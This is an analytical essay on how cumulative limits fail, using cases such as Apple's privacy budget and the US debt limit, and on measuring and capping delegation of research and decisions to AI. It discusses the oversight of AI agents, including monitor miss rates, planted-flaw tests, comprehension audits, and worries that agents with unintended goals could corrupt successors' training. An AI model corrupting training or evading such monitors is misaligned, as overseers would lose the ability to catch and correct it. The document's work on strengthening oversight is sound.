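Australia's creep rule deliberately permits a slow takeover. Other limits allow harm because of how people count, set or revise them. The total may reset before the harm has faded, or there may be nobody adding up the small permissions that count toward it. Legislators may raise the limit whenever it starts to restrict activity, or an interested party may influence the baseline.

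### A total that resets

Differential privacy is a method of collecting statistics about a population while revealing little about any one person. A phone or computer adds random noise to each piece of data before sending it. The privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), measures how much the data can still reveal.

In the simplest case, a phone answers a yes-or-no question and sends the false answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), where e is about 2.718. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73% of the time. The phone of someone whose true answer is yes is then about 2.7 times as likely to send a "yes" as the phone of someone whose true answer is no. One reply can therefore change an observer's odds by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7, whatever those odds were before.

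Losses from successive releases add up. If each release has its own independent noise, the factors multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). After n releases, therefore,

total loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Suppose the phone answers the same question every day for 30 days, with ε = 1 each time. The total loss can be as high as 30. An observer who takes the more common answer will be right more than 99% of the time, even though 27% of the individual answers are false.

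Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy, but it did not publish the privacy losses it allowed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by reverse-engineering the software, in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). The loss for each item was 1 or 2, which was normal in the research literature. But a computer could send several items a day, and the software renewed the allowance daily.

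| Type of data | Loss per item | Items a day | Loss per day | Loss in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| **Total** | | | **16** | **480** |

Links into apps did not yet seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum privacy loss there was 6 a day, or 180 in 30 days. On iPhones it was 14 a day, or 420 in 30 days. A single day at 16 gives a very weak guarantee, because an observer's odds can grow by a factor of e¹⁶, or about 9 million. An observer who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion could be 90% sure by the end of the day, and after a month the bound places almost no limit on what the observer could learn.

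These figures are upper limits, and people who type little lose less privacy. Apple also sent no user or device identifiers with the data, which may make it harder to link one day's report to the next. Tang and colleagues leave open how much protection this gives.

A cumulative budget stops working when unused allowance carries over without limit, as in a token bucket that never overflows. Someone who used no emoji for 20 days and then typed 20 in a day, two in each of ten languages, would send ten that day and ten the next. Limits on speed have the same weakness if people can save up change for later, and a delay in AI development could likewise end in a burst of progress.

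The software also took one from the balance for each item sent, whether the loss was 1 or 2, so Apple could increase the loss per item without using up the allowance any faster. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues found that Apple had doubled the loss per emoji, allowed more emoji in each report and added new types of data, such as websites visited. The permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29.

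The sign of this failure is a counting period shorter than the time over which the harm builds up. Each day's loss can stay within the limit while the total keeps growing. Tang and colleagues propose default limits on both the daily loss and the loss over a device's lifetime, and want to let users see and adjust the rate. The drawback is that, at 14 a day, a lifetime cap of 100 would end collection after about a week. A designer can justify a reset only by showing that the harm from one period has largely gone before the next begins, as it does in a lake that clears quickly.

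### Permits that nobody adds up

The Blueberry River case, *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), was the first in which a court held that the combined effects of many projects could infringe a treaty, according to Hamilton and Ettinger's *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (2021). The evidence before the Supreme Court of British Columbia came partly from maps. The court accepted studies from 2016 and 2018 that found 73% to 85% of the land was within 250 metres of a disturbance and 84% to 91% was within 500 metres, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*.

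These percentages measure how widely industry had spread, not how much land it had cleared. A road 10 metres wide and a kilometre long clears one hectare but puts about 50 hectares within 250 metres of a disturbance. An official who looked only at the cleared area in each application would have missed most of the effect on hunting and trapping.

The province had known of the First Nation's concerns for a decade, according to *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* (Terry, Fortier and colleagues, 2021). The court ordered the province to negotiate rules with the First Nation for managing cumulative effects.

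Oil and gas permits all count toward a single cap of 750 hectares of new disturbance a year, agreed in 2023. British Columbia's regulation bars the energy regulator from issuing a permit that would exceed the cap. Half of each area's allowance goes to companies with at least 2% of the rights to the area's main gas formation, in proportion to their holdings. If a company holds 20% of the rights in an area capped at 200 hectares, it gets 20 hectares. The regulator allocates the other half, along with anything the companies leave unused, based on factors such as how far a project reuses disturbed land and how much the company will invest per hectare. It also reports the permitted disturbance to the First Nation.

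The cap covers only oil and gas, although the permits at issue in the case also included logging. It is also set in hectares, whereas the maps measured distance from a disturbance. If companies used all 750 hectares for narrow roads through undisturbed land, they could put about 37,500 more hectares within 250 metres of a disturbance in a single year. Caps on length, which the regulation allows, would address this better.

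For 2023, the regulation also reserved 110 hectares of the cap for four older applications. A separate ban on new disturbance in certain high-value areas exempted another 128 older applications. New limits often exempt projects already under way, which can be fair to people who have spent money under the old rules, but a designer should include these exemptions when calculating what the limit permits.

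The First Nation, which the cap is meant to protect, can itself exempt a project from counting toward the cap, so a company cannot get an exception just by persuading the province. But the payments it receives under the agreement may increase with oil and gas revenue, as the law firm Cassels notes, so the First Nation may have a financial reason to agree. The agreement also provides for annual reviews and a formal review after three years. A $200 million restoration fund, described by the law firm Fasken (2023), could reduce the area of land already disturbed.

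A simple way to detect this failure is to ask for the total so far. If each office can give only the figure for its own permits, nobody is enforcing a limit on the total. Fixing this requires a single running total and a body with a duty to refuse any permit that would push it over the limit. Limits on speed also need related parties' figures to be added together, which is why Australian law counts associates' votes together.

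### A limit that rises whenever it binds

The US debt limit caps the total the federal government may owe. This level threshold on total debt is equivalent to a budget for net borrowing that never resets, so in principle it avoids the weakness in Apple's system.

Congress keeps changing the debt limit, which dates from 1917. The Congressional Research Service counts 103 modifications, and its *Clearing the Air on the Debt Limit* counts 18 between 2002 and 2021, nearly one a year. The table shows what has happened since August 2021.

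| Date | Change | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Limit returns after a two-year suspension | $28.4 trillion |
| October 2021 | Increase of $480 billion | $28.9 trillion |
| December 2021 | Increase of $2.5 trillion | $31.4 trillion |
| January 2025 | Limit returns after a 19-month suspension | $36.1 trillion |
| July 2025 | Increase of $5 trillion | $41.1 trillion |

The debt limit rose by about 45% in four years. After each suspension, it returned at a level that covered the debt built up in the meantime. The second suspension added $4.7 trillion to the limit, although Congress never voted on that figure.

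The main weakness of the U.S. debt limit is that it applies too late. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* explains that raising the limit authorises no new spending and only lets the government pay for commitments that Congress and earlier presidents have already made. Once the debt reaches the limit, the alternative to an increase is default, which the Treasury says would be catastrophic. Few members of Congress want to let that happen. An older Treasury count lists 78 changes to the limit since 1960, 49 under Republican presidents and 29 under Democrats, so Congress changes it whichever party holds the White House.

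The Treasury can also put off the decision through "extraordinary measures". In 2021 it used certain civilian retirement funds to keep paying the government's bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit Since 2011*. In 2025 such measures began on 21 January and lasted until July.

Even with frequent increases, the debt limit may have slowed the growth of debt by giving Congress regular occasions to argue about borrowing. Some increases are reasonable, because a larger economy can support more debt and inflation reduces the value of each dollar owed. But a lender or taxpayer could not use the limit to predict how much the government will owe in ten years.

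A limit on a total stops working if it stays just above the actual total and everyone expects it to be raised before it binds. One fix is to apply the limit when people make the commitments that add to the total. For government debt, that means limiting the tax and spending laws that create the need to borrow. Another is to choose a consequence for reaching the limit that the authorities are willing to impose. An employer can move a worker who has reached the annual radiation limit to other duties, but a government cannot safely stop paying its debts.

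Rules for changing the limit also help. If an increase takes effect only after several years, the people who approve it cannot use it to escape their own immediate difficulty. The authority should also have to give a reason related to the harm the limit is meant to prevent. For example, new evidence that each tonne of carbon causes less warming would justify enlarging a carbon budget, but the fact that emissions have almost used it up would not.

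### A baseline that someone can choose

Many limits restrict the increase over a baseline, so a higher baseline permits a higher total. The US Clean Air Act contains limits of this kind for places where the air is cleaner than national standards require. They allow pollution to rise by a fixed amount, called an increment:

ceiling = the lower of (baseline + increment) and the national standard.

The federal rule, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, limits how far the annual mean of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) can rise above a baseline. This limit, called an increment, is 17 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and 4 in large national parks and wilderness areas. In an example from Stensvaag (2005), *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, the national standard is 50 and the baseline is 20, so the ceiling in an ordinary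 area is 37. If someone mistakenly measures the baseline as 30, the ceiling becomes 47, and pollution can rise by 27 instead of 17.

The baseline date can have as large an effect as a measurement error. An area's baseline date is the day a company submits the first complete application to build or expand a major source of the pollutant there. Pollution from small sources before that date becomes part of the baseline, while any later increase uses up the increment. Suppose the increment is 17 and the concentration starts at 20 and rises by 1 a year. If the first application comes immediately, the ceiling is 37. If it comes ten years later, the baseline is 30 and the ceiling is 47.

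Developers therefore gain from a late baseline date where pollution is rising, and people who want cleaner air gain from an early one. These interests reverse where pollution is falling. Vehicle emissions of nitrogen dioxide fell between 1980 and 1988, so a 1988 baseline was lower in some cities than a 1980 baseline would have been. Stensvaag adds that a company that gets its permit first may welcome a low ceiling, because the ceiling can keep a competitor out.

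The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to avoid these problems by setting one national date, 7 August 1977. A federal appeals court struck this down in 1979. Congress had deliberately tied the date to the first application so that the applicant would supply the air measurements. As a result, baseline dates differ across the country, appearing, in Stensvaag's phrase, "like flashbulbs at a rock concert". For particles and sulphur dioxide, however, emissions from major plants whose construction began after 6 January 1975 count against the increment even if the local baseline date is later.

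States could also restart the count of pollution growth by redrawing the boundaries of their baseline areas. Stensvaag found that at least 20 states had changed these boundaries, and that the EPA had not refused a request in more than 20 years. Massachusetts had a single area for nitrogen dioxide, where growth in pollution from small sources had counted against the increment since December 1988. In 1991 the EPA let the state split this area into 351 cities and towns. Growth continued to count in four of them, but in the other 347 it stopped counting until a new application arrived. The previous three years of growth in those 347 places no longer counted against the increment either, and would instead raise their future baselines.

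The EPA called the change uncontroversial and said it did not enlarge the increment. The figure in the rule stayed the same, but the ceiling could now be higher. The agency's argument for smaller areas was reasonable, since one new plant could otherwise restrict growth hundreds of kilometres away, where its smoke had no measurable effect. To prevent abuse, it barred states from drawing an area smaller than the zone that a major plant significantly affects. States could still have redrawn their boundaries without restarting the count, as North Dakota did in 1990 by keeping its existing dates and baselines.

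Another part of the same rule lets plant owners choose a baseline directly. Altering an existing plant can trigger a full review if emissions would rise enough. The owner measures the increase from the average over any 24 consecutive months in the past ten years, or the past five for power stations. Suppose a factory emitted 500 tons of sulphur dioxide a year in its busiest two years but now emits 300, and a project would raise this to 530. That is 230 tons above present emissions, but the project avoids the review because it is only 30 tons above the busiest period, and the threshold for a significant increase is 40 tons a year.

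Giving owners some choice of years is defensible, because a recession or a long repair can make recent emissions unusually low. The rule also requires owners to subtract emissions that broke the legal limits at the time, and factories must also subtract emissions that would exceed current limits. But an owner allowed to pick two years out of ten will usually pick those with the highest emissions. An average over the whole period would reduce the effect of an unusually low year without letting owners pick a peak.

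One warning sign is that the people under a limit can influence the date, area or period of its baseline. Another is a rush of activity before the count begins, as in British Columbia, where companies submitted a surge of proposals after the First Nation sued. The safest baseline is one that an independent body measured before anyone announced the limit. Publishing the ceiling as well as the permitted increase would make later changes to the baseline easier to see.

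### A checklist for a draft limit

Drafters can first test a draft by calculating the most it would permit over ten years if everyone used every allowance, reset and exemption. Apple's settings in the table above would permit a privacy loss of about 58,400. No maximum can be calculated for the US debt limit because Congress can change the limit at any time. If drafters cannot calculate a maximum, or would not accept it, they should revise at least one of the terms below.

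| Term | What the draft should settle | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Period | When the count restarts, and why the earlier harm no longer matters by then | Each period's report shows compliance, but nobody publishes the running total |
| Unit | What counts as one unit, and whether each unit does about the same harm | People can do more harm without using more of their allowance |
| Account holder | Whose use counts together, and who must refuse a request that would exceed the total | Splitting a project or a company creates a second allowance |
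| Baseline | The date, the area and the method of measurement, all fixed in advance | The people under the limit supply the figure or can redraw the area |
| Who may change the number | Who decides, on what evidence, and how long before the change takes effect | The people who want an increase can approve it alone, with immediate effect |
| What happens at zero | Which activity stops, for how long, and what exceptions apply | The penalty is so damaging that nobody expects the authorities to use it |

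## Choosing what to count as delegation to AI

Radiation limits are set in sieverts and carbon budgets in tonnes, but delegation to AI has no agreed unit. A workable unit is one that a firm can measure and add up across teams, with a total that rises whenever the firm delegates more. Choosing one is difficult because people can hand over a lot of work without handing over authority over it, and vice versa.

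### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, study how AI companies delegate their own research to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They divide this "handoff" into three parts:

- **Execution** covers work such as writing research code and preparing training data.
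- **Review** covers checking the quality of agents' work and watching agents for harmful behaviour.
- **Decision-making** covers choosing what to research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

They worry mainly that an agent with goals its developers did not intend could corrupt the training or testing of its successors. If AI also does the reviewing, fewer people would be able to notice.

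Delegation of execution has gone furthest. The research group Epoch AI proposed a scale of six automation levels for research tasks, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "AI leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

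Anthropic applied this scale to its own AI research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. The share of work delegated to AI was therefore over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on the lowest level that counts as delegation.

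Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's newly merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By November it was above 90%. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

People review very little of what these agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or roughly one in every one to two million. At OpenAI, people review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions. These figures understate how much people see because they cover only dedicated safety reviews and exclude researchers reading agents' results during ordinary work.

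Decision-making is the least delegated part. The report's detailed section finds that people still make the consequential decisions, although its summary warns that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The 26% figure is consistent with the detailed section, because at AL4 a person approves the result. There are early signs of change in the choice of experiments. In a study Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and the scoring method.

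### Two firms with the same share

Suppose two AI firms each carry out 1,000 tasks a month, and AI does 900 of them in both.

| Type of task | Tasks a month | Done by AI in Firm A | Done by AI in Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | 900 | 900 | 800 |
| Reviewing that work | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Choosing projects and approving releases | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900 (90%)** | **900 (90%)** |

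In Firm A, people can reject any piece of work and decide what the firm does next. In Firm B, the remaining staff write code for projects that AI chose, and AI judges whether their code is good enough. A cap on the share of tasks would treat the two firms alike. If every task takes a person one hour, a cap based on staff time would also treat them alike, since people work 100 hours a month in each firm.

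Weighting tasks by their stakes distinguishes the firms. If a coding task counts as 1, a review as 5 and a decision as 100, AI accounts for 38% of the total in Firm A and 96% in Firm B. But if a decision counts as only 10, Firm A's figure rises to 62%, so whether it meets a 50% cap depends on the choice of weights.

Separate counts for execution, review and decisions avoid this problem. Firm A has delegated 100% of execution and none of the rest, while Firm B has delegated 89% of execution and all of the rest. A regulator could then set a loose cap on execution and strict caps on review and decisions, without deciding how many lines of code equal one product release.

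Even a separate count can fail to show whether AI-led tasks are concentrated in a few lines of research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 could be spread evenly, so that people lead most of the work in every line, or they could include every task in two of the lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

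AI's share of work also depends on the total amount of work, which AI changes. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI does not account for this effect. If a firm's staff do 100 tasks and AI adds 300 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is 75%, although the staff have handed over nothing. Anthropic reports a similar case from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software that one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

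Each additional percentage point also speeds up a project more when AI already does a larger share of it. If AI does a fraction p of a project in negligible time and people do the rest at their old pace, the project goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that automating the last task that still needs a person could greatly accelerate AI progress while barely changing the measurements.

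### Five possible units

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. They recommend using several together because each has weaknesses. They designed the metrics for monitoring. A metric used for a cap must also be hard to game, since a firm near its limit has a reason to lower the figure without delegating less. The table shows how well five candidates would suit a cap.

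| Unit | Can a firm measure it? | Does it add up? | How could a firm game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Yes, given a standard list of tasks | Poorly, since tasks differ in size and importance | Split the work that people do into more tasks |
| Decisions weighted by stakes | With difficulty | Only with agreed weights | Have a person sign whatever AI recommends |
| Staff time | Yes, with tracking software | Yes, in hours | Log time without paying attention |
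| Compute or spending | Yes, largely from existing accounts | Yes, in dollars or computing operations | Relabel its use, or run more efficient models |
| Permissions without human review | Yes, from access rules | Only if every firm lists the same actions | Combine many powers in one permission |

**Share of tasks** is the easiest unit to explain but also the easiest to manipulate. If the cap is 50% and AI does 60 of a firm's 100 tasks, the firm can get under the cap by splitting each of the 40 human tasks in two. AI's share then falls to 43% with no change in who does what. A standard list of tasks, drawn up by someone outside the firm, would make this harder.

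Counting **decisions weighted by stakes** comes closest to measuring authority. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company makes a major decision, such as launching a large training run. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. The answers would be subjective, and staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

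A human signature also doesn't prove that a person made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They suggest testing approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the approvers reject.

**Staff time** could be measured with software that records how long researchers spend writing code, running experiments and checking AI's output. Hours are easy to add up, but the same total can mean opposite things. Time spent on checking rises when AI takes over execution, then falls when AI takes over the checking as well. A low figure could therefore come from a firm that delegates almost nothing or almost everything. Headcount has a similar flaw, since a company may hire more people as long as a few human tasks delay the rest.

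**Compute or spending.** AI companies already track their computing power closely. One of Chan and colleagues' metrics is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. A firm that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on other research costs has a capital share of 60%. If the price of compute halves, the share falls to 43%, although AI does the same work. A large training run would raise the share without any new delegation.

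A narrower measure is the compute that a company uses to run AI agents for its own staff. This is closer to delegation, but it measures how much the agents do rather than how much authority they have. OpenAI used about 880,000 agent-hours (about 10,000 agents for 88 hours) to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, whereas an agent could approve the release of a dangerous model in seconds. A fixed compute budget also allows twice as much delegation if new models need half as much compute per task. Apple's privacy allowance had the same weakness because it counted items regardless of each item's privacy loss.

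**Permissions without human review.** A company that uses agents already has to decide what they may do alone, such as changing production code or starting a training run. A written list of these rules shows directly what authority people have given up. But practice may differ from the rules if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A count of permissions means little, because "may edit documentation" and "may release models" would each count as one.

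The most practical choice is probably to combine two measures. A regulator could list the decisions that people must make themselves. Examples from Pistillo and colleagues include large training runs, deployments and any weakening of the oversight of agents. They report that Anthropic is considering such a requirement but has not said which decisions it would cover.

For everything else, the regulator could count the compute that agents may allocate to experiments without a person's approval. This amount can be added up across teams, and it tracks how much agents could do on their own. The rules would have to prevent a manager from approving a year's experiments with one signature, and the regulator would have to tighten the limit as models became more efficient.

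Companies supply nearly all of this information and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues note. They suggest confidential reporting to governments, since data on compute and major decisions are commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators already face this obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, even though METR had unusually good access.

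### The oversight gap

A cap on any of these units treats all delegation as a cost, even when people check the work well. Chan and colleagues focus instead on the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

They use "oversight" to mean that people both understand the research process and use that understanding to control it. A company's oversight capacity limits how much oversight it can achieve, but the company may leave some of that capacity unused to save time or money.

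Suppose a firm's AI work needs 1,000 hours of checking a month. Its staff could do 600 hours but do only 400. That leaves 600 hours of checking undone, 400 for lack of capacity and 200 from neglect. If the AI work then doubles and nothing else changes, the shortfall grows to 1,600 hours. AI's share of tasks might hardly move, because the firm was already delegating nearly all of its execution.

Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. AI tools can help with the checking, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But AI may produce work that people find harder to understand, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. The net effect could be to narrow the gap or widen it, so a firm has to measure it.

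Nobody can observe how many hours of checking a piece of work needs, but a firm can measure how often errors get through. Chan and colleagues propose tracking defects in AI-generated work according to how much human review it received. However, some defects take months to surface, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a defect in a piece of research.

Planting known flaws gives a faster answer. Suppose testers hide 200 flaws in agents' work. AI monitors flag 180 of them, and human reviewers recognise 150 of those as real problems. The remaining 50 of the 200 get through, a miss rate of 25%. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this measure and note that US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers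 who check what the monitors flag. Such a test would probably understate the miss rate, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

Whether people can review only a tiny share of activity and still catch what matters depends on the monitors' miss rate. Fifty transcripts a week may be enough if the monitors reliably pick the right fifty. If they don't, people could review ten times as many and still leave almost everything unread.

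The speed of oversight matters as well as its accuracy, because an agent can keep doing damage until someone stops it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden increase in flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. If the time between an agent's action and its remedy grows, the company is delegating faster than its oversight capacity can grow.

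### Testing whether staff understand the work

Oversight depends on understanding, which none of the units above measures directly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing this understanding with something like an oral examination. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of research, then question the people responsible at short notice. Those people must explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main choices, without using AI to produce their answers.

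The team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on every important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since science can't yet explain that. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

A company would need relatively few audits to discover a widespread problem. If a fraction f of its projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

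1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of its projects fail, the company needs to audit 17 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, or 90 if only 5% fail. Finding one failure gives auditors a reason to look more closely, though they can't infer from it how common failures are.

Some evidence suggests that developers' understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, they found that code volume has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because fewer comments could mean better code.

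The audit has an advantage over task shares as a unit for a cap, because a failed audit has a clear meaning at any level of automation. But it would miss some transfers of authority, since Firm B's staff might understand their code perfectly and still have no say over what the firm does with it.

Bodkin and colleagues also observe that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on research automation, but neither has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger a limit. Anthropic's safety policy does have thresholds for research automation, but they concern the automation's effects. One version, which Chan and colleagues quote, refers to compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

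Such thresholds are hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The think tank IFP proposes a more direct approach, in which policymakers would identify the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for those.

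### Delegation outside AI companies

The figures for other employers are much less detailed, and many come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* finds that 86% of the organisations it surveyed use coding agents for production code, the software that their customers or staff rely on, and that 42% trust agents to lead development work under human oversight. These are shares of organisations, not of work, so a firm that lets an agent fix one bug counts the same towards the 86% as a firm that lets agents write everything.

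Usage data give a better idea of how people delegate. In 2025, 77% of business use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface followed an automation pattern, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

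None of these figures shows who held authority over the result. An automated request might sort a company's email or reject a job applicant, and each would count as one use. The data also cover only one supplier's customers, so they cannot give a total for an industry or country.

These sources don't cover public decisions, which matter most for gradual disempowerment. To cap delegation by a benefits office, for example, a regulator would need to know how many claims AI decided or made recommendations on, how often officials changed the outcome, and whether a claimant could have a person reconsider the case. It would also need to know whether the office still had enough trained staff to take the work back. An office where officials overturn 5% of AI's recommendations may be supervising a good system or approving a bad one without much thought. Planted errors would help to distinguish the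 two cases, as they would in an AI company.

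## Capping the total extent of delegation to AI

A regulator who has chosen a unit for delegation still needs a reason to cap the total, since checking each use of AI separately would be easier. The argument for a cap has four premises:

1. Transfers of work and authority to AI add up, so many small ones can do harm that none would do alone.
2. Beyond some critical total, people could no longer take back what they had handed over.
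3. Someone can measure the total.
4. A cap set below the critical total would hold.

The total extent of delegation to AI is a stock, because work that people take back no longer counts towards it. A cap on it is therefore a level threshold that, like the US debt limit, works as a budget that never resets.

### Adding up unlike transfers

One objection to the first premise is that transfers differ in kind. A hospital that lets AI book appointments hands over a different kind of decision from a court that lets AI pass sentences, so the two can't simply be added. Radiation protection and climate policy add unlike things by weighting each type of radiation or gas by its effect. Scientists have measured those effects, but nobody has measured how much influence people lose through each kind of transfer.

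Some transfers may also do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments depend on citizens both for taxes and for staff in the police and army, who can refuse orders. If AI profits replace the taxes, human soldiers can still refuse orders, and if AI replaces the soldiers, a government that lives on income tax still needs a productive population. A government that makes both changes loses both reasons to treat its citizens well.

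A separate cap for each function deals with much of this. Officials can count court sentences without comparing them to hospital appointments, and another rule can forbid dangerous combinations. The premise is therefore sound within a function, but it doesn't support a single total for a whole society.

### Taking the work back

Many transfers are easy for one firm to reverse but hard for every firm to reverse at once. A firm that dislikes its AI bookkeeper can cancel the subscription and hire a person, but if every firm did this together, they would all compete for the same few bookkeepers. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning a skill, and firms may stop teaching it, as soon as they expect AI to take it over. A transfer can therefore become harder to reverse before it happens.

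Suppose an agency needs 1,000 caseworkers to do its work without AI, and each experienced caseworker can train two newcomers a year, so its staff can triple every year. If it has kept 100 caseworkers, it can be back at full strength within three years. If it has kept 10, it needs five years, so going from 90% to 99% delegation adds two years to the recovery. If it delegates the last 1% too, it has no caseworkers left to train newcomers and has to find the expertise elsewhere, so the loss may be permanent.

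A single institution, then, plausibly has a point of no return, which depends on how many trained people remain. The claim that a whole society has one is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become irreversible partly because a state with AI surveillance and AI security forces could stop protests before they had any effect. That is a reason to worry about those uses of AI, but it doesn't provide a figure for a general cap.

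### Choosing a cap without knowing the critical total

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several national measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. These measures could move in different directions. They also need a baseline, because algorithms already handled some trading, logistics and product recommendations before the current generation of AI.

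Even with a perfect measure of delegation, a regulator would not know where to set the cap. As with other unknown thresholds, the regulator could assume that the critical total is equally likely to lie anywhere above the present level and choose an acceptable risk of crossing it, but no evidence supports that assumption. Radiation regulators, by contrast, have an estimate of the risk per sievert.

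A regulator could instead base the cap on what people would be able to take back, which an organisation can test. Let c be the fraction of the work that has to continue if the AI becomes unusable, and let m be the number of times their normal workload that trained staff could handle in an emergency. People's normal share of the work must then be at least

c / m.

If 60% of an agency's claims cannot wait, and its staff could temporarily handle 1.5 times their usual load, people should normally decide at least 40% of claims, which caps AI's share at 60%. Staff could then cover the urgent claims if the AI were switched off. The agency could check its estimates of urgent claims and staff capacity by switching the AI off for a week. This method preserves the agency's ability to return decisions to people, but managers may still keep a harmful system because it is cheap.

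### Whether a cap would hold

The fourth premise is the weakest. A general cap would prevent the most benefit where AI is most useful, so the pressure to raise it would grow as AI improved, much as Congress raises the US debt limit whenever borrowing nears it. A cap could also backfire if only some countries adopted it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies may then be those whose people have lost the most influence.

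Narrow caps are easier to justify. A government gives up very little by reserving the decision to launch nuclear weapons for people, whereas a ban on AI in logistics would put its whole economy at a disadvantage. Existing rules and proposals are all narrower than a cap on total delegation, and most are not budgets.

| Form | Is it a budget? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | No, it is a list of exceptions | Everything off the list, and reliance on AI's advice for decisions on it |
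| Minimum human share | No, it is a level threshold on AI's share | Growth in the total amount of AI work |
| Case-by-case approval | No, unless the approver also limits the running total | Any number of separate approvals |
| Compute total | Yes for one model or output, but not across models | The number of models and what people use them for |

### Reserved decisions

The simplest cap is a list of decisions that only people may make. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should not delegate key decisions to AI, and gives life-and-death and judicial decisions as examples of inappropriate automation.

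Some such rules are already law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Britain inherited this rule, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 limited the general ban to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

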